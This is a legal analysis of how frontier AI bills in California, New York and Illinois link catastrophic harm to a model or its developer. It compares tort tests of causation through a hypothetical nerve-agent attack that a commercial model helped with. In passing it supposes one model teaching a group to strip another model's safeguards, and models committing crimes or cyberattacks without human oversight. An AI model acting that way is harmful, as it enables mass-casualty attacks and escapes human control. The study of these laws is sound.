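# "Caused or materially enabled": the causal link between AI models and catastrophic harm in frontier AI bills

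## The bills and the parts of a critical-harm definition

Frontier AI bills place legal duties on the companies that train the largest AI models. Five of the best-known come from California, New York and Illinois, and three of those are now law. All five deal with catastrophes, such as an attack with a biological weapon or a crime that a model commits without a person directing it. Each requires a specified causal link between the harm and a model or its developer, so a catastrophe is not covered merely because someone involved in it used a model. The wording of that link varies from bill to bill.

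Suppose a group, one of whom has a chemistry degree, sets out to make a nerve agent. They find most of the method in textbooks and buy second-hand equipment. Over several weeks of questions, a commercial AI model helps them past a step they had been unable to complete. They release the agent in a railway station, killing or seriously injuring sixty people. Do those sixty count against the company that trained the model? Without the model, the group might have completed the step a month later, or might never have completed it. Only the group chose to attack. The company may have tested the model for exactly this use and found little to worry about, or it may never have tested for it.

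### Five measures in three states

California moved first with the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), usually called SB 1047. It would have applied mainly to models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost over $100 million. Both houses passed it at the end of August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. A year later he signed SB 53, a lighter law that relies on published safety plans and reports to the state. The Center for AI Safety's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* describes it as the weaker sequel to SB 1047. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the text, dates its enactment to 29 September 2025.

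New York's RAISE Act has had two texts. The legislature passed the first, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December as part of a deal to replace much of it. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), Hochul had reportedly threatened to veto the bill unless it adopted California's text, and its sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, kept several of the original provisions. Hochul signed the agreed amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026). It repealed the whole original article, including its definition of critical harm. Some later summaries still mix the two versions. *Illinois Enacts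 AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), for example, gives New York's threshold as 100 people, the figure in the original act, although the current threshold is more than fifty.

Illinois considered two very different bills in the same spring. Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), on 4 February 2026. It would limit developers' liability, and OpenAI backed it, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026). The bill was returned to the Senate's Assignments committee on 22 May, the last action listed on the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) status page. On 21 May, the Senate had passed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, by 52 votes to 5. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) shows that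 the House passed SB 315 by 110 to 0 on 27 May and that Cunningham joined as a chief co-sponsor the same day. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July.

| Measure | Introduction | Passage | Governor's decision | Status in December 2026 | Key term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | February 2024 | August 2024 | Veto, September 2024 | Never became law | Critical harm |
| California SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | Signature, 29 September 2025 | In force since January 2026 | Catastrophic risk |
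| New York RAISE Act, original text | March 2025 | June 2025 | Signature, 19 December 2025 | Repealed by the amendment | Critical harm |
| New York RAISE Act, amended text | January 2026 | March 2026 | Signature, 27 March 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Catastrophic risk |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2025 | May 2026 | Signature, 6 July 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties start in 2028 | Catastrophic risk |
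| Illinois SB 3444 | February 2026 | None | None | Not enacted; no action since 22 May 2026 | Critical harm |

New York is preparing to enforce its law. It opened a registration portal for large developers in November 2026 (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026), and a week later the attorney general announced a dedicated AI unit (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Congress could still override the states, and a June House draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan would displace state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

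### Taking a definition apart

The table's last column divides the measures into those that define critical harm, which is an outcome, and those that define catastrophic risk, which is the chance of such an outcome. Both definitions have the same five parts: a harm threshold, a causal link, a list of pathways, some exclusions, and a duty elsewhere in the law that uses the definition. The nerve-agent case has to get past each part before the sixty victims have any legal consequence for the developer.

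The three laws enacted so far set the harm threshold at more than fifty people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, so the railway attack, with sixty casualties, meets it. The attack would not meet the threshold in the original RAISE Act or SB 3444, which both require 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage. An earlier draft of SB 53 also required more than 100 people, according to a California State Assembly analysis. SB 1047 set a damage threshold of $500 million but used the term "mass casualties" instead of a number of people, so a court would have had to decide whether sixty was enough.

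The enacted laws also require the harm to arise from "a single incident". Ten attacks with twelve victims each, 120 in total, would not meet the definition unless a court treated the series as one incident. The original RAISE Act and SB 3444 have no such requirement.

The next part of the definition is the causal link. SB 1047, the original RAISE Act and SB 3444 all use "caused or materially enabled", while the enacted laws use "materially contribute". SB 3444 links the harm to the model itself, whereas the enacted laws link it to the company's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of the model. This broader wording covers the theft of badly guarded weights as well as a sale to a customer.

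The harm must also occur in one of the ways the definition lists. Every version lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, though the enacted laws count only "expert-level assistance" with them. Helping the group with a difficult step in the synthesis may well qualify, but helping it draft purchase orders would not.

The pathways matter even more for hacking. SB 1047 covered a model that gave "precise instructions" for a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. In the enacted laws, a cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out with no meaningful human oversight. If a hacker steers a model step by step through an attack on a power grid, the attack could therefore do billions of dollars of damage and still fall outside the definition, provided the model never escapes anyone's control. This is true however broadly "materially contribute" is read.

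SB 1047 and the enacted laws also exclude harm from information that people can already get elsewhere (the public-information exclusion) and harm that a model does together with other software without contributing materially (the combined-software exclusion). The enacted laws add an exclusion for lawful activity of the federal government. The original RAISE Act and SB 3444 contain none of these. If the group's textbook set out the missing step as clearly as the model did, the developer could argue under SB 53 that the information was public. Under SB 3444, that fact would bear only on whether the model had "materially enabled" the attack.

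### One definition, several duties

California's SB 1047 used a single definition of critical harm for almost all of its requirements. Before release, a developer had to assess whether its model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling such a harm, and keep records detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the tests. The bill also banned release if the risk of such a harm was unreasonable. Developers had to disclose their assessments to the attorney general every year and report within 72 hours any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. Widening the causal link in the definition by even one word would have changed all of these duties.

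The enacted laws do not ban release. A large developer must write and publish a "frontier AI framework", a document explaining how it manages catastrophic risk, and summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about the risk. It must also report any "critical safety incident", which includes harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The deadline for reporting is 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois, but all three states require a report within 24 hours when lives are in imminent danger.

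So in these three states, the sixty victims in the railway station count against the developer only in that the company has to report them. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* puts the maximum penalty for failing to report at $1 million in California, and at $3 million in New York for a repeat violation. The penalty does not depend on the number of victims. Only the attorney general can sue under any of the three laws, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. A victim's family seeking compensation would have to rely on other law, such as negligence.

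SB 3444, a bill in the Illinois General Assembly, would apply to that lawsuit. A developer would not be liable for a critical harm if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A broad causal link would therefore shield developers from lawsuits over more deaths, whereas in SB 1047 it would have required them to hold back more releases. Because of the bill's threshold, a developer that met these conditions would be shielded if there were a hundred victims but not if there were sixty.

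### But-for causes, substantial factors and intervening actors

The terms for these links come from tort law, the part of civil law that decides who must pay for an injury. Suppose a man leaves his van unattended with the keys in the ignition, and a thief drives it away and hits a cyclist two streets later.

Leaving the keys there was a *but-for cause* of the injury if the injury would not have happened otherwise. The test compares what happened with what would have happened if only that one act had been different. If the thief was carrying a tool that would have started the van just as quickly, the cyclist would have been hurt anyway, so leaving the keys was not a but-for cause.

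A *substantial factor* is a contribution that is more than remote or trivial, and this is the usual test in California negligence law. It often gives the same result as the but-for test, but a contribution can meet either test without meeting the other. If the owner's brother had separately given the thief a spare key, either key would have been enough, so neither would be a but-for cause. A court may still treat both as substantial factors. The bakery is a but-for cause of the cyclist's injury, since the owner would not have stopped without it, but nobody would call it a substantial factor.

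*Foreseeability* concerns what a sensible person in the owner's place could have expected beforehand. A theft is easy to foresee on a street where vans are stolen every month, and much harder to foresee at the end of a private farm track. Foreseeability also has degrees, since the owner might foresee that a theft could happen without thinking it probable.

The thief is an *intervening actor*, a person whose own act comes between the owner's carelessness and the injury. The thief's crime does not automatically relieve the owner of liability. Courts commonly ask whether the crime was foreseeable, and an extraordinary or deliberate act is more likely to break the chain of causation. In the nerve-agent case, the intervening actors are the people who released the agent.

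Of all these texts, the original RAISE Act came closest to spelling out the tests. Under it, harm by an "intervening human actor" would result from a developer's activities only if those activities were a substantial factor in the harm, and if the actor's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence and could have been prevented or mitigated by better design, security or safety protocols. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* notes that the amendment dropped this language. Elsewhere, legislators used the word "materially" without defining it, so a court would have to work out which test, if any, it stands for.

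### Risk before release, responsibility after a harm

Judges developed these tests for injuries that had already happened. Once the cyclist has been hurt, a court can hear evidence about what the thief had in his pockets. When the owner parked the van, there was no thief yet, and he had to judge how likely it was that leaving the keys in the ignition would end with somebody hurt, and whether that risk was too great to take for a loaf of bread. Figures on local thefts would have helped him.

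The two judgments often differ. Most people who leave their keys in the ignition find the van where they left it, but they were still careless. Under SB 1047, a developer that released a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm would have broken the law even if nobody misused it. A developer whose model posed only a small, well-managed risk could have complied with the ban even if an attacker later used the model.

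Most of these measures require the developer to judge risk before any harm occurs, but their wording suits a court deciding afterwards what caused it. SB 1047's ban depended on the risk that a model "will cause or materially enable" a critical harm. Under the enacted laws, the developer has to consider a "foreseeable and material risk" that its activities "will materially contribute" to mass death or damage. To apply either phrase before release, a company has to imagine an attack, the attackers and what they already know, then estimate how much of the result would be attributed to the model. A test can show how much further a sample of people get on a task with the model than without it, but not whether a particular group with a particular chemist would never have succeeded without it.

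The mismatch was clearest in the original RAISE Act, because the clause on intervening actors was part of the definition used in the ban on deployment. A developer deciding whether to release a model would have had to predict whether another person's future crime would count as a probable consequence of the release.

Some provisions do deal with harm that has already occurred, and SB 3444 deals only with such harm. Under SB 1047, a "violation that causes death", or certain other injuries, carried a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model trained with $200 million of computing power, the maximum penalties would be $20 million and $60 million. The developer's violation had to cause the harm, so showing that the model had helped the attackers would not have been enough. The California Legislature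 also tried to prepare for such disputes by requiring developers, before release, to take reasonable care that critical harms resulting from a model's actions could be accurately traced to it.

Incident reporting under the enacted laws also comes after the harm, but it leaves little time to investigate the causes. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours for reporting can start once the developer knows enough to form a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. After the railway attack, the company might have to judge the model's contribution before the police had recovered the attackers' laptops. Reporting would not settle who was to blame, and the amended RAISE Act lets developers argue that another person, entity or factor was responsible for the harm.

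## What "caused or materially enabled" meant in SB 1047

SB 1047 was the first of these measures to link a catastrophe to a model with the words "caused or materially enabled". California legislators added "materially" late in the drafting, and because Newsom vetoed the bill, no court ever had to decide what the word added. The evidence of its meaning is the bill's text, its drafts, two committee analyses and two explanations from the sponsors' side that do not quite agree.

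### How "materially" got in

In the March 2024 draft, a developer's duties depended on whether its model had a "hazardous capability". Roughly, this meant that someone could use the model to enable a catastrophe that would be significantly harder to cause without it.

That wording lasted until June, when the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replaced it. In *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), its analysis for a hearing on 18 June, the committee objected that the bill alternated between "hazardous capabilities" and "critical harms" and defined one by reference to the other. Its amendments kept only critical harm, defined as any of the listed harms "caused or enabled by" a covered model or a covered model derivative (a copy of a covered model, including some modified copies). Adding "caused" also made the definition fit better with the pathway in which a model commits a crime with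 nobody directing it, since such a model is not enabling anyone.

The new text was inconsistent. A developer had to assess whether its model was reasonably capable of "causing" a critical harm and install safeguards against "causing" one. But it could not release the model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model "can cause or enable" one. Read literally, the developer did not have to assess whether its model could enable a critical harm, even though an unreasonable risk of that would bar release.

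Legislators added "materially" within the next two months. The committee's June definition lacks the word, but the California Legislature's text of 22 August has it almost everywhere. FastDemocracy, a bill-tracking site, lists Assembly amendments on 20 June, 3 July, 19 August and 22 August. The word most likely came from the 19 August amendment, which followed a committee vote on 15 August to pass the bill with changes, but it could have come from the 3 July amendment.

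The August date fits the only public reason given for the amendment, which appears in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* by Nathan Calvin, then senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's three sponsors. Calvin describes a bad actor who modifies a safe model until it is highly dangerous. If that person could have built a dangerous model from scratch just as easily, and the developer's model did not help, he writes, ordinary tort law would not treat the developer as having caused or materially enabled the harm. He says the amendment was meant to clarify that SB 1047 did not override this rule.

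That is a reason for tying the harm to the developer. Calvin doesn't separately explain "materially", but it seems meant to exclude trivial help. "Enabled" on its own could cover an attacker who asked a model to translate a shipping label.

### Where the phrase appears in the final text

The California Legislature's enrolled *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) uses the phrase in its definition of critical harm and in nearly every duty that relies on that definition.

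| Provision | Wording | What does the causing or enabling |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of critical harm | "caused or materially enabled" | A covered model or derivative |
| Exclusion (A), public information | "caused or materially enabled" | Information that the model outputs |
| Exclusion (B), combined software | "caused or materially enabled" | A covered model together with other software |
| Exclusion (C) | "not caused or materially enabled" | The developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model |
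| Reportable incident: unauthorised use | "cause or materially enable" | Someone's use of the model |
| Safety protocol: protections | "causing or materially enabling" | The model or derivative |
| Safety protocol: testing | "causing or enabling" | The model or derivative |
| Assessment and safeguards before release | "causing or materially enabling" | The model; for safeguards, derivatives too |
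| Ban on release | "will cause or materially enable" | The model or derivative |
| Annual statement to the attorney general | "may reasonably cause or materially enable" | The model or derivatives |
| Whistleblower protection | "causing or materially enabling" | Any AI model, covered or not |

The bill defines a critical harm as one that a covered model caused or materially enabled, and the ban repeats that language. Read with the definition, the ban bars a developer from releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a harm that a covered model caused or materially enabled. The repetition usually makes no difference, because both parts refer to the same model. But the definition refers to "a" covered model, which need not be the developer's own.

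Suppose one company's model shows a group how to strip the safeguards from a second company's model, and the second model then supplies the missing step in making a nerve agent for an attack. The second model materially enabled the attack, so the attack is a critical harm. The first model arguably enabled that critical harm too, without providing any information about chemistry. Legislators may have intended this result, since the safety protocol had to describe how testing addressed the possibility that someone could use the model to modify a model, or create another covered model, in a way that might cause or materially enable a critical harm.

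SB 1047's whistleblower clause would have protected employees who reported that an AI model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, "including a model that is not a covered model". But the bill counted a harm as critical only if a covered model or derivative caused or materially enabled it. On a literal reading, a smaller model could not have posed a risk of critical harm unless a covered model was also involved. A court would probably have avoided this result by reading "critical harm" in the clause to mean the listed kinds of catastrophe. The problem arose because the bill put the causal link in the definition of critical harm, so the link applied wherever the term appeared.

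Section 22603(a)(3)(C) omitted the word "materially". It required the safety protocol to identify a testing procedure that took reasonable care to evaluate whether a model, or its derivatives, posed an unreasonable risk of "causing or enabling" a critical harm. Courts often presume that a legislature that changes its wording means to change the rule. On that reading, developers had to test for any enabling at all and then decide, for the assessment and the ban, how much of it was material. This would be a sensible way to test, since developers can't know whether a model's help matters until they have measured it.

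It is more likely a leftover from an earlier draft. The committee's June version of the clause had "causing or enabling", and the August amendments changed the words around it. The enrolled bill also uses "causing or enabling" in a passage directing a state agency to consider comparable federal thresholds, where a deliberate distinction would be hard to explain. The difference also matters less than it appears, because the harm being tested for is still a critical harm, and the definition of critical harm includes "materially".

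A less visible change affected the ban, which in June applied if there was an unreasonable risk that the model "can" cause or enable a critical harm. The enrolled bill replaced "can" with "will". A model kept inside a laboratory, with strong filters and a few vetted users, may well be able to help someone make a nerve agent but be very unlikely to do so. A developer could rely on the filters and vetting under "will", but it is not obvious how they would matter under "can".

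Exclusion (C) removes harms that do not result from the developer's own handling of the model. For the railway attack, the model and the developer would usually both meet the "materially enabled" test or both fail it, because if the model's answers materially enabled the attack, so did the company's decision to create and release the model.

When someone modifies a model and uses it to cause harm, it can be unclear whether the original release materially enabled that harm, even if the modified copy did. Suppose a group downloaded an open-weight model and fine-tuned it on its own chemistry data. The modified copy could be a covered model derivative, and it plainly helped the group. Whether the original release did depends on how much the group needed that particular model as a starting point. If a rival's open model would have served equally well, the developer could argue that its release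 made no difference.

"Storage" covers stolen weights, as it does in the later laws, and "use" covers a company that never released the model. None of the four listed acts has to be wrongful. In an ordinary negligence case, the jury considers whether the careless part of the defendant's conduct caused the injury. Under exclusion (C), a harm could stay within the definition because the release materially enabled it, even if the developer had released the model carefully. Carelessness became relevant through the bill's duties and the penalties for violating them.

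### Three readings of "materially enabled"

Neither the August text nor the enrolled bill defines the phrase. Under the June draft, a new state body called the Frontier Model Division would have written model jury instructions for cases under the bill, and those might have included a definition. The August amendments removed the Division and gave its remaining tasks to the Government Operations Agency, which would have issued guidance on preventing critical harms but no jury instructions. A judge would have had to choose among at least three readings.

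The **but-for cause** reading has the most direct support. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a walkthrough from the sponsors' side, explains exclusion (C) by predicting that judges will often consider whether the developer's act was a "but-for cause" of the harm. It contrasts cases where the attacker could "have just caused the harm anyway" with cases where the attack would never have happened without what the developer did.

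Some cases fall between those alternatives. The group with the chemist might have been able to finish the nerve agent without the model in another month, but might instead have quarrelled and given up after a week. The usual test in tort law is what *would* have happened, so if the group would have given up, the model is a but-for cause. A court that considered only whether the group *could* have finished would not hold the developer liable.

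Calvin's account differs. In his example, the bill doesn't cover the harm if the attacker could have managed "just as easily" and the developer's model "didn't help". If the attack would have been much harder without the model, then the model did help, so on Calvin's wording the bill still seems to cover the harm. He concludes that the developer is liable only if its model "materially enabled the malicious actor", which repeats the bill's term without defining it. The walkthrough therefore supports a but-for test, while Calvin's example is close to a test of whether the model helped at all.

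Calvin said he aimed to leave ordinary tort law alone. In California, the test for causation under that law is whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, which is not a plain but-for test. The leading case is *Mitchell v. Gonzales*, a 1991 California Supreme Court decision. A twelve-year-old boy who could not swim drowned on a lake trip with a friend's family. The jury found that the friend's parents had been negligent but that their negligence was not a "proximate cause" of the death. The court thought the standard instruction on proximate cause, which contained a but-for test, had probably misled the jurors. It told trial courts to stop using that instruction and to use the substantial factor test instead.

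Six years later, in *Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois*, the same court applied the test to asbestos. A worker with lung cancer may have breathed fibres from a dozen manufacturers' products, and no doctor can say which fibres started the tumour. The court required the worker's family to show only that exposure to the defendant's product was, in reasonable medical probability, a substantial factor in contributing to his risk of developing cancer. The court also warned against putting too much weight on the word "substantial". A contribution only has to be more than negligible or theoretical.

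The phrase "more than remote or trivial" appears in number 430 of California's standard civil jury instructions. Under that instruction, a reasonable person must consider the conduct to have contributed to the harm, but the conduct need not be the only cause. An optional last sentence adds that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it. Judges omit that sentence when there were two independent causes and either would have been enough, because but-for reasoning gives its oddest answers there. In most cases, then, the California test includes a but-for test.

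The reasoning in *Rutherford*, which lets a claimant succeed without tracing the particular asbestos fibre, is attractive for AI cases but may not apply as well to them. Asbestos fibres leave no record of where they came from, while a group's conversations with a commercial model may still be on the developer's servers. SB 1047 also required developers to take reasonable care that critical harms could be accurately attributed to their models, so a court might be less forgiving of gaps in the proof.

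On a literal reading, a model "materially enabled" harm if it gave **any help that was not trivial**. To enable something is to make it possible or easier, and "materially" excludes help too small to matter. This reading does not require working out what the attackers would have done without the model.

The bill's text gives this reading fair support. If "materially enabled" required the same proof as "caused", it would add little, and courts try not to treat a legislature's words as surplus. The bill also directed courts to construe it liberally "to effectuate its purposes". But "caused" may have covered a model acting by itself and "enabled" a model helping a person, with the same test of causation for both. And Calvin's explanation of exclusion (C) depends on what the attacker could have done without the developer's model, which is irrelevant under this reading.

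Four versions of the nerve-agent case show where the readings differ. In each, an ordinary person could not look up the missing step, so the public-information exclusion does not settle the matter.

| What happened | But-for cause | Substantial factor | Any non-trivial help |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model was the only source of the missing step | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Two models each supplied the whole step, to different members of the group | No, for either | Yes, for both | Yes, for both |
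| The model supplied the step, but a chemist had already agreed to supply it the next day | No | Probably not | Yes |
| The model saved the group two days out of six months | Probably not | Probably not | Depends on whether two days is trivial |

In the sole-source case, the link between model and attack is easy to establish on every reading. A strict but-for test looks worst in the two-model case. Each developer can argue that the attack would have gone ahead with the other's model, so neither model enabled it, even though both supplied the step. California courts developed the exception to their but-for rule for this kind of problem.

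In the chemist case, the group had an alternative ready but never used it. The exception for two sufficient causes does not obviously help the state, because only one cause operated. The optional sentence in the jury instruction would then apply, and the developer would probably win under both of the stricter readings. It would lose if any non-trivial help were enough, since the model did provide the step. This case may be the most realistic of the four, because a determined group will often have another route and the developer will have good reason to look for it.

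The time-saving case depends on how narrowly one describes the harm. Most of the people in the station on Tuesday would not have been there on Thursday, so the two days changed who was harmed. However, SB 1047 defined the harm by its kind, as the use of a chemical weapon "in a manner that results in mass casualties", and an attack of that kind would have happened without the model. A court using the walkthrough's question, whether the attackers could have caused "the harm anyway", would probably have adopted this broader description. If the model had saved five months instead of two days, the developer's position would be weaker under either description, because a plan that runs for another five months can fail in many ways, including discovery by the police.

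The substantial-factor reading seems the best guess at how a California court would have interpreted the phrase. It is consistent with Calvin's promise to leave the background law in place, and judges already use a jury instruction for it routinely. It would also keep both developers from escaping liability in the two-model case. The main argument against it is that the legislature did not use the term "substantial factor", even though it was well known.

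### How sure the developer had to be

The causal phrase defined the kind of contribution a developer had to look for. A separate phrase set how confident the developer had to be that the danger was absent or under control, and that phrase changed twice during the same months.

In March, a developer could make a "positive safety determination" if it could "reasonably exclude" the possibility that its model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). The developer had to allow for a margin of safety and for later modifications to the model, and it certified the result under penalty of perjury.

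The California Legislature's text of 5 June replaced this with "provide reasonable assurance" that the model did not have a hazardous capability and would not come close to having one. Under a new definition, reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". The text also renamed the determination the "limited duty exemption". Two weeks later the Assembly committee abolished the exemption and moved the standard to the safety protocol, which now had to provide reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm.

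The August amendments changed "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" throughout. Calvin explains that models can behave in unexpected ways and nobody could foresee every potential harm. He describes reasonable care as the most common standard in existing tort liability, meaning the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation.

These are different kinds of standard. Suppose a developer runs 200 test sessions in which trained chemists try to get the model to help them past a difficult step, and none succeeds. Under the March wording, the developer has to argue from these failures that the model lacks the capability. That argument is statistically weak, because no successes in 200 independent attempts is still compatible, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with a true success rate of about 1.5 percent per attempt. If the real rate were 1 percent, a user who tried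 300 times would have about a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The chemists may also have missed a way of asking that somebody else will find.

Under the June wording, the same 200 sessions have to support assurance, though not certainty, about how the model will turn out, while under the August wording they are evidence about the developer's conduct. The enrolled bill listed four considerations as "relevant but not conclusive" to whether the developer had taken reasonable care: the quality of its safety protocol, how faithfully it followed the protocol, how the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously it investigated and managed the risks. A company that ran 200 serious sessions when its competitors ran 50 would have had good evidence of reasonable care, even if the model later turned out to be dangerous.

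This changes how much the choice of reading matters. Under a broad reading of "materially enabled", "reasonably exclude" would have required the developer to rule out every non-trivial form of help. "Reasonable care" is much less demanding under the same reading, because the developer only has to look sensibly for such help and take reasonable steps against it. The August package relaxed the confidence standard and probably narrowed the causal link as well, both of which favor developers.

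The ban on release did not fit this pattern. It applied whenever there was "an unreasonable risk" that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm, with no mention of the developer's care. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* describes this as a risk that a reasonable person would not find reasonable. A careful company would normally satisfy both standards. But if its tests, however good, had missed something that made release unreasonably risky, the ban as written would still have applied.

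### The objection that developers had to prove a negative

The business groups opposing SB 1047 argued that it demanded proof that a model lacked a dangerous capability, and that nobody could supply such proof. This was partly because tests can show that a capability is present but can never quite show that it is absent. The March draft also called for the determination before training, when there was no model to test.

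CalChamber (2024), the news site of the California Chamber of Commerce, made the timing complaint the day after the bill passed the Senate Judiciary Committee in April. It called the requirements confusing and infeasible, and its main example was the duty to make a positive safety determination before starting to train a covered model. In a longer submission, quoted in the committee's analysis, a coalition led by the Chamber called this a "perpetual catch-22" because developers had to train a model to learn whether it was safe, but could not train it until they had determined that it was. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, argued more broadly that developers would have to guard against "every conceivable harm - and many inconceivable ones".

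The Senate Judiciary Committee answered that the coalition had misread the bill. A developer had to determine *whether it could* make a positive safety determination, and "no" was an acceptable answer. The committee expected most developers to give that answer before training. They could then train the model if they first put protections in place, including cybersecurity measures, a way to shut the model down and a written protocol, and tested it afterwards. On this view, developers had to prove a negative only to qualify for an exemption.

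That answers the catch-22 well. It answers the point about logic less completely, because an exemption that hardly anyone can obtain has little value, and the draft separately barred training if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. Still, the early drafts did more to limit the negative developers had to prove than the objectors allowed. By June, a developer could qualify by showing that its model would score lower on the relevant benchmarks than a model that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities", and would be no more capable in general. Good-faith mistakes did not count as violations if the developer reported them within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it complied. That month's draft also expected developers to foresee far less than every conceivable harm. A risk, or a weakness in testing, counted as foreseeable if another developer of a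 comparable model, or certain standards and testing bodies, had already identified it.

Both sides agreed that hazardous capabilities were difficult to rule out. In the same analysis, the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, justified the computing threshold by saying that without testing it was "impossible to rule out" such capabilities in the next generation of models. Opponents concluded that the law should not require developers to rule them out, while Wiener concluded that it should require developers to test.

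By June the Chamber had repeated the catch-22 argument against the limited duty exemption, and this time the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection agreed that it was confusing to ask for the assessment before the model existed. The committee removed the exemption, partly because the bill presumed that models above the threshold were inherently risky, and it saw little sense in fully excusing some of them. Every developer of a covered model would now have to write a protocol and assess the risks.

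The objection about proving a negative fits some drafts better than others. It fits the March text best, because "reasonably exclude the possibility" explicitly requires developers to prove a negative, although failing to do so led to more duties and not to a prohibition. It fits the 5 June text more loosely, because reasonable assurance expressly fell short of certainty. After the committee's June amendments, developers no longer had to show that a capability was absent. They did have to identify tests sufficient to provide reasonable assurance that the model did not pose an unreasonable risk, which is a milder negative to prove. Many models with some dangerous knowledge could pass if their safeguards were good enough.

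By August, little of the objection still applied. Developers had to take reasonable care to evaluate whether the model posed an unreasonable risk, and a conscientious test could satisfy that duty whatever it found. The amendments also addressed the rest of the timing problem. Developers no longer had to specify every test before training. Instead, before release, they had to record the tests they had actually run. Calvin attributed this change to testing being an iterative process. The ban on release remained, and a company defending a release would still have had to argue that the model posed no unreasonable risk. But regulators ask the makers of many dangerous products for that kind of argument, and it is much less demanding than having to rule out a possibility.

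## Wording that compares the world with and without the model

SB 1047's final text left judges to decide whether "materially enabled" called for a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. A spring 2024 draft of SB 1047 and a May 2025 draft of New York's RAISE Act had included that comparison in their definitions. Both made a developer's duties depend on *counterfactual uplift*, meaning how much easier or more likely a harm becomes with the model than without it. Legislators dropped both tests before the bills passed, but a court that reads "materially enabled" or "materially contribute" as a comparison would face the same choices as the drafters.

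### Two drafts that spelled out the comparison

The April 2024 text of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), used the term "hazardous capability". A covered model had one if somebody could use it to enable a listed harm that would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model".

In that draft, "critical harm" meant any harm on the list, whether or not a model contributed to it. The causal link was in the definition of "hazardous capability". A developer could not release a model if there remained an unreasonable risk that someone could use its hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm. The ban did not apply if the model's help would not make such a harm significantly easier to cause, however many people the attackers might kill.

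A jury might also have considered this comparison. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the jury instructions planned under the bill were for lawsuits by people injured by a model's hazardous capability.

New York's test applied to a narrower set of cases, those in which an intervening human actor inflicted the harm. The New York State Senate's A print, an amended version of the bill, covered harm only if a large developer had "caused or materially enabled" it by creating, using, storing or releasing a frontier model. Harm by such an actor counted only if the developer's activities had made it "substantially easier or more likely" that this person would cause it.

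The condition was only a minimum, so a developer whose activities met it could still argue that they had not "materially enabled" the harm. It did not apply when a model committed a crime largely by itself. It also did not last long. Open States' *A 6453* (2025), which tracks the companion bill in the Assembly, dates that bill's A print to 16 May 2025 and its B print to 9 June. The New York State Senate's B print, which became the original RAISE Act, had a substantial-factor clause instead.

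### Easier or likelier, by how much, and for whom

Difficulty and probability often change together, but a model can change one without the other. A well-funded government laboratory might be certain to produce a nerve agent eventually, and a model might make the work easier by cutting it from two years to six months. A model might also persuade a hesitant chemist to carry out an attack he already knows how to do, which makes the attack more likely but no easier. The chemist's case could have satisfied New York's A print, which covered both difficulty and probability, but not California's hazardous-capability test, which covered only difficulty.

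Neither draft specified a unit for measuring difficulty. A model might save the nerve-agent group one month out of seven and also spare it from recruiting a second chemist. The time saved is modest, but not needing another skilled person may determine whether the plot is possible.

The drafts didn't say how large the difference had to be either. A court would probably have read "significantly" as "to an important degree" rather than in the statistical sense, in which even a tiny effect can be significant if the sample is large enough. New York's "substantially easier or more likely" is also grammatically ambiguous. If "substantially" applies only to "easier", any increase in likelihood is enough. It more naturally applies to both, since legislators who required a substantial gain in ease are unlikely to have accepted the slightest gain in likelihood.

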